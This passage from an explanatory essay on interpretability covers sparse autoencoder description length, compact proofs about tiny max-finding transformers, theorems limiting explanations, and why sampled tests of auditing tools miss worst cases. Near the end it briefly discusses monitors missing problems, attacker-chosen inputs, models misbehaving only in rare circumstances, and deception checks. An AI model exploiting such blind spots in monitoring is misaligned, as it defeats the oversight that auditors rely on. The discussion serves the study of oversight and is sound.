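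Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such descriptions with a second condition, which they call independent additivity. A reader must be able to understand a list of features by understanding each one separately. Otherwise the reader would have to consider how the features interact, and 25,000 latents form over 300 million pairs.

With both conditions, the criterion gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. The researchers compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error. SAEs with very few active latents memorized whole digits, and those with many learned small fragments. The shortest descriptions came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes.

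Description length also affects which concepts a summary names. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE could add a third latent for "A and B together". This lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19, so an SAE trained only to keep few latents active will add it. But the average description grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the third latent cuts the description from 0.94 to 0.69 bits. Both versions keep all the information about A and B, but they give the reader different lists of the model's concepts.

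### Short explanations and guarantees

An auditor may want a guarantee that a model behaves in a certain way, not just a good description of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a guarantee remains when the explanation gets shorter.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

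One can prove this without understanding the model by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation shortens the proof by letting one calculation cover many inputs. The proof has to assume worst-case values for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover.

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
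| Split the model into its separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two varying parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy that the researchers can prove falls as the proofs get shorter, because shorter proofs rely on approximations that don't fully match the model. Better explanations reduce this loss. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity at the same time.

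Small errors were the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the model's matrices with simple, quite accurate approximations. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so its estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large. Suppose a model has 1,000 unexplained parts, each with an error of 0.01. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3, compared with 10 if they all point the same way. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

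Later work suggests that this is a serious problem for larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, an SAE that covers many layers with one set of latents. For whole language models, even small ones, the resulting guarantees are too weak to rule anything out. The method did give a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer.

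Much of the error arose where several features affected the same neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, adding a penalty for such overlaps. They kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. In one layer, this preserved 63% of the crosscoder's "loss recovered" score, compared with 10% without the penalty. So developers can design these tools to produce explanations that are easier to prove things about, although a proof for a model like Claude is a very long way off.

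### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that trying to explain large models step by step is misguided. They point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times more than the paragraph or so (less than a kilobyte) that a person can work with. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

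A short explanation can cover the typical cases, but the greater worry is that it will leave out the rare ones. Much of a large model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the situations where something goes wrong.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation less complex than the model must give a different answer on at least one input. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same function, so it would have the same complexity.

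The exceptions to a readable summary can be rare, as they are for the tiny transformers. "It outputs the largest number" is much simpler than any of their sets of weights, yet it correctly predicts what an average model does on 99.92% of inputs, failing on about 13,000 of 16.8 million. Rao's theorem guarantees that exceptions exist, but it doesn't show that they are common or dangerous. A large weights file doesn't show this either, because a large network can compute a nearly simple function.

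Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. Leaving out small terms, and measuring everything in bits, they prove that

prediction cost + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Suppose an explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a computer could calculate the model's exact output probabilities from it. A code based on those probabilities takes about −log₂ p bits to specify the right answer, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the length of its shortest description. If the shortest description is 1,000 bits and the code is 200 bits, the explanation must be at least about 800 bits.

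Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex world can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. But for a single prompt, their inequality can't rule out an explanation about as long as the answer, such as 500 tokens for a 500-token answer, because quoting the answer is always one way to describe it. The inequality may require a longer explanation if the model's internal states count as part of the answer, which their framework allows. They advise giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the application.

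That advice is close to the best reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, which is that many safety questions have short answers. The answer to "Is the model trying to deceive the user?" takes one bit, however large the model is. Similarly, a doctor can report that a patient has a fever without describing every cell. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably agree, because they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. Their argument counts much more against complete step-by-step explanations than against summaries of one property.

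A short answer can be hard to get right. Whether a 1,000-digit number is prime is a yes-or-no question, but nobody can answer it by glancing at the digits. Similarly, one sentence describes what the tiny transformers do, but proving it took millions of operations.

Researchers can also ask several questions about one activation. The 8,300-bit limit applies to each text, so 16 texts could hold all 131,000 bits of the vector. Reading that much would be tedious, but 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a million cases. Activation oracles let researchers ask questions this way, with the drawbacks described earlier.

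Linear probes don't have to turn activations into text. When Li and colleagues trained simple probes to read the invented people's attributes from activations, the probes did about as well as LIT. The researchers considered a probe's answers more likely to come from the activations, since a probe has no built-in information about the world. But a probe works only for a property that researchers already know to look for.

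Knowing the question also reduces how much text an auditor has to read. The published verbalizers write about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every position of a 2,000-token conversation would produce about 260,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions to find out which positions are worth reading when an auditor is looking for a particular threat, such as an instruction hidden in a document. On three of their four datasets, reading the best 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all. They chose positions based on the conversation's structure, which worked because the threats in each dataset tended to appear in the same places, but an unexpected problem could appear anywhere.

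### Typical inputs and worst cases

Whether a summary is good enough depends partly on who chooses the inputs. If the inputs come from ordinary use, the summary's average performance may be all that matters, and researchers can measure that by sampling. For example, if a monitoring tool misses none of 10,000 random prompts that each contain a certain problem, researchers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000. That rate is excellent for catching rude replies, but it allows up to about 300 misses if the problem comes up a million times, which is too many if one miss could be catastrophic.

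Testing a summary on a sample of inputs provides much weaker evidence if an attacker chooses the inputs the model later receives, because the attacker will look for inputs where the summary is wrong. A model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances poses a similar problem. In both cases, the relevant measure is the largest error on any input, which can be large even when the average error is tiny.

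The counting argument and Rao's theorem are about this worst case. They rule out a short summary that distinguishes every possible state, or a simpler explanation that is right on every input, but a short summary can still be excellent on ordinary text. Usable information, description length and FVE are all averages, so good scores are evidence only that a summary works on inputs like those tested. The point about edge cases becomes a safety argument only if the dangerous cases are among those the summary drops. That is plausible for rare behaviours, but it depends on the particular model and does not follow from compression.

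Researchers can sometimes get a stronger conclusion by narrowing the claim. Rao shows that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than an equally accurate explanation of the whole model. An attribution graph for one prompt takes advantage of this, but it leaves other prompts unexplained. Similarly, a proof about one MLP layer doesn't cover the rest of the network.

An auditor can also check each activation's reconstruction error and set aside the activations that a tool rebuilds badly. This catches large omissions, including ones on unusual inputs that come up during the audit, but not small omissions that are decisive.

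The gap between typical and worst cases matters most when a tool finds nothing. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might clear a model because the tool produced no alarming description. Finding nothing is reassuring only if there is evidence that the tool would have revealed the problem, and for large models that evidence still comes from samples and planted flaws.
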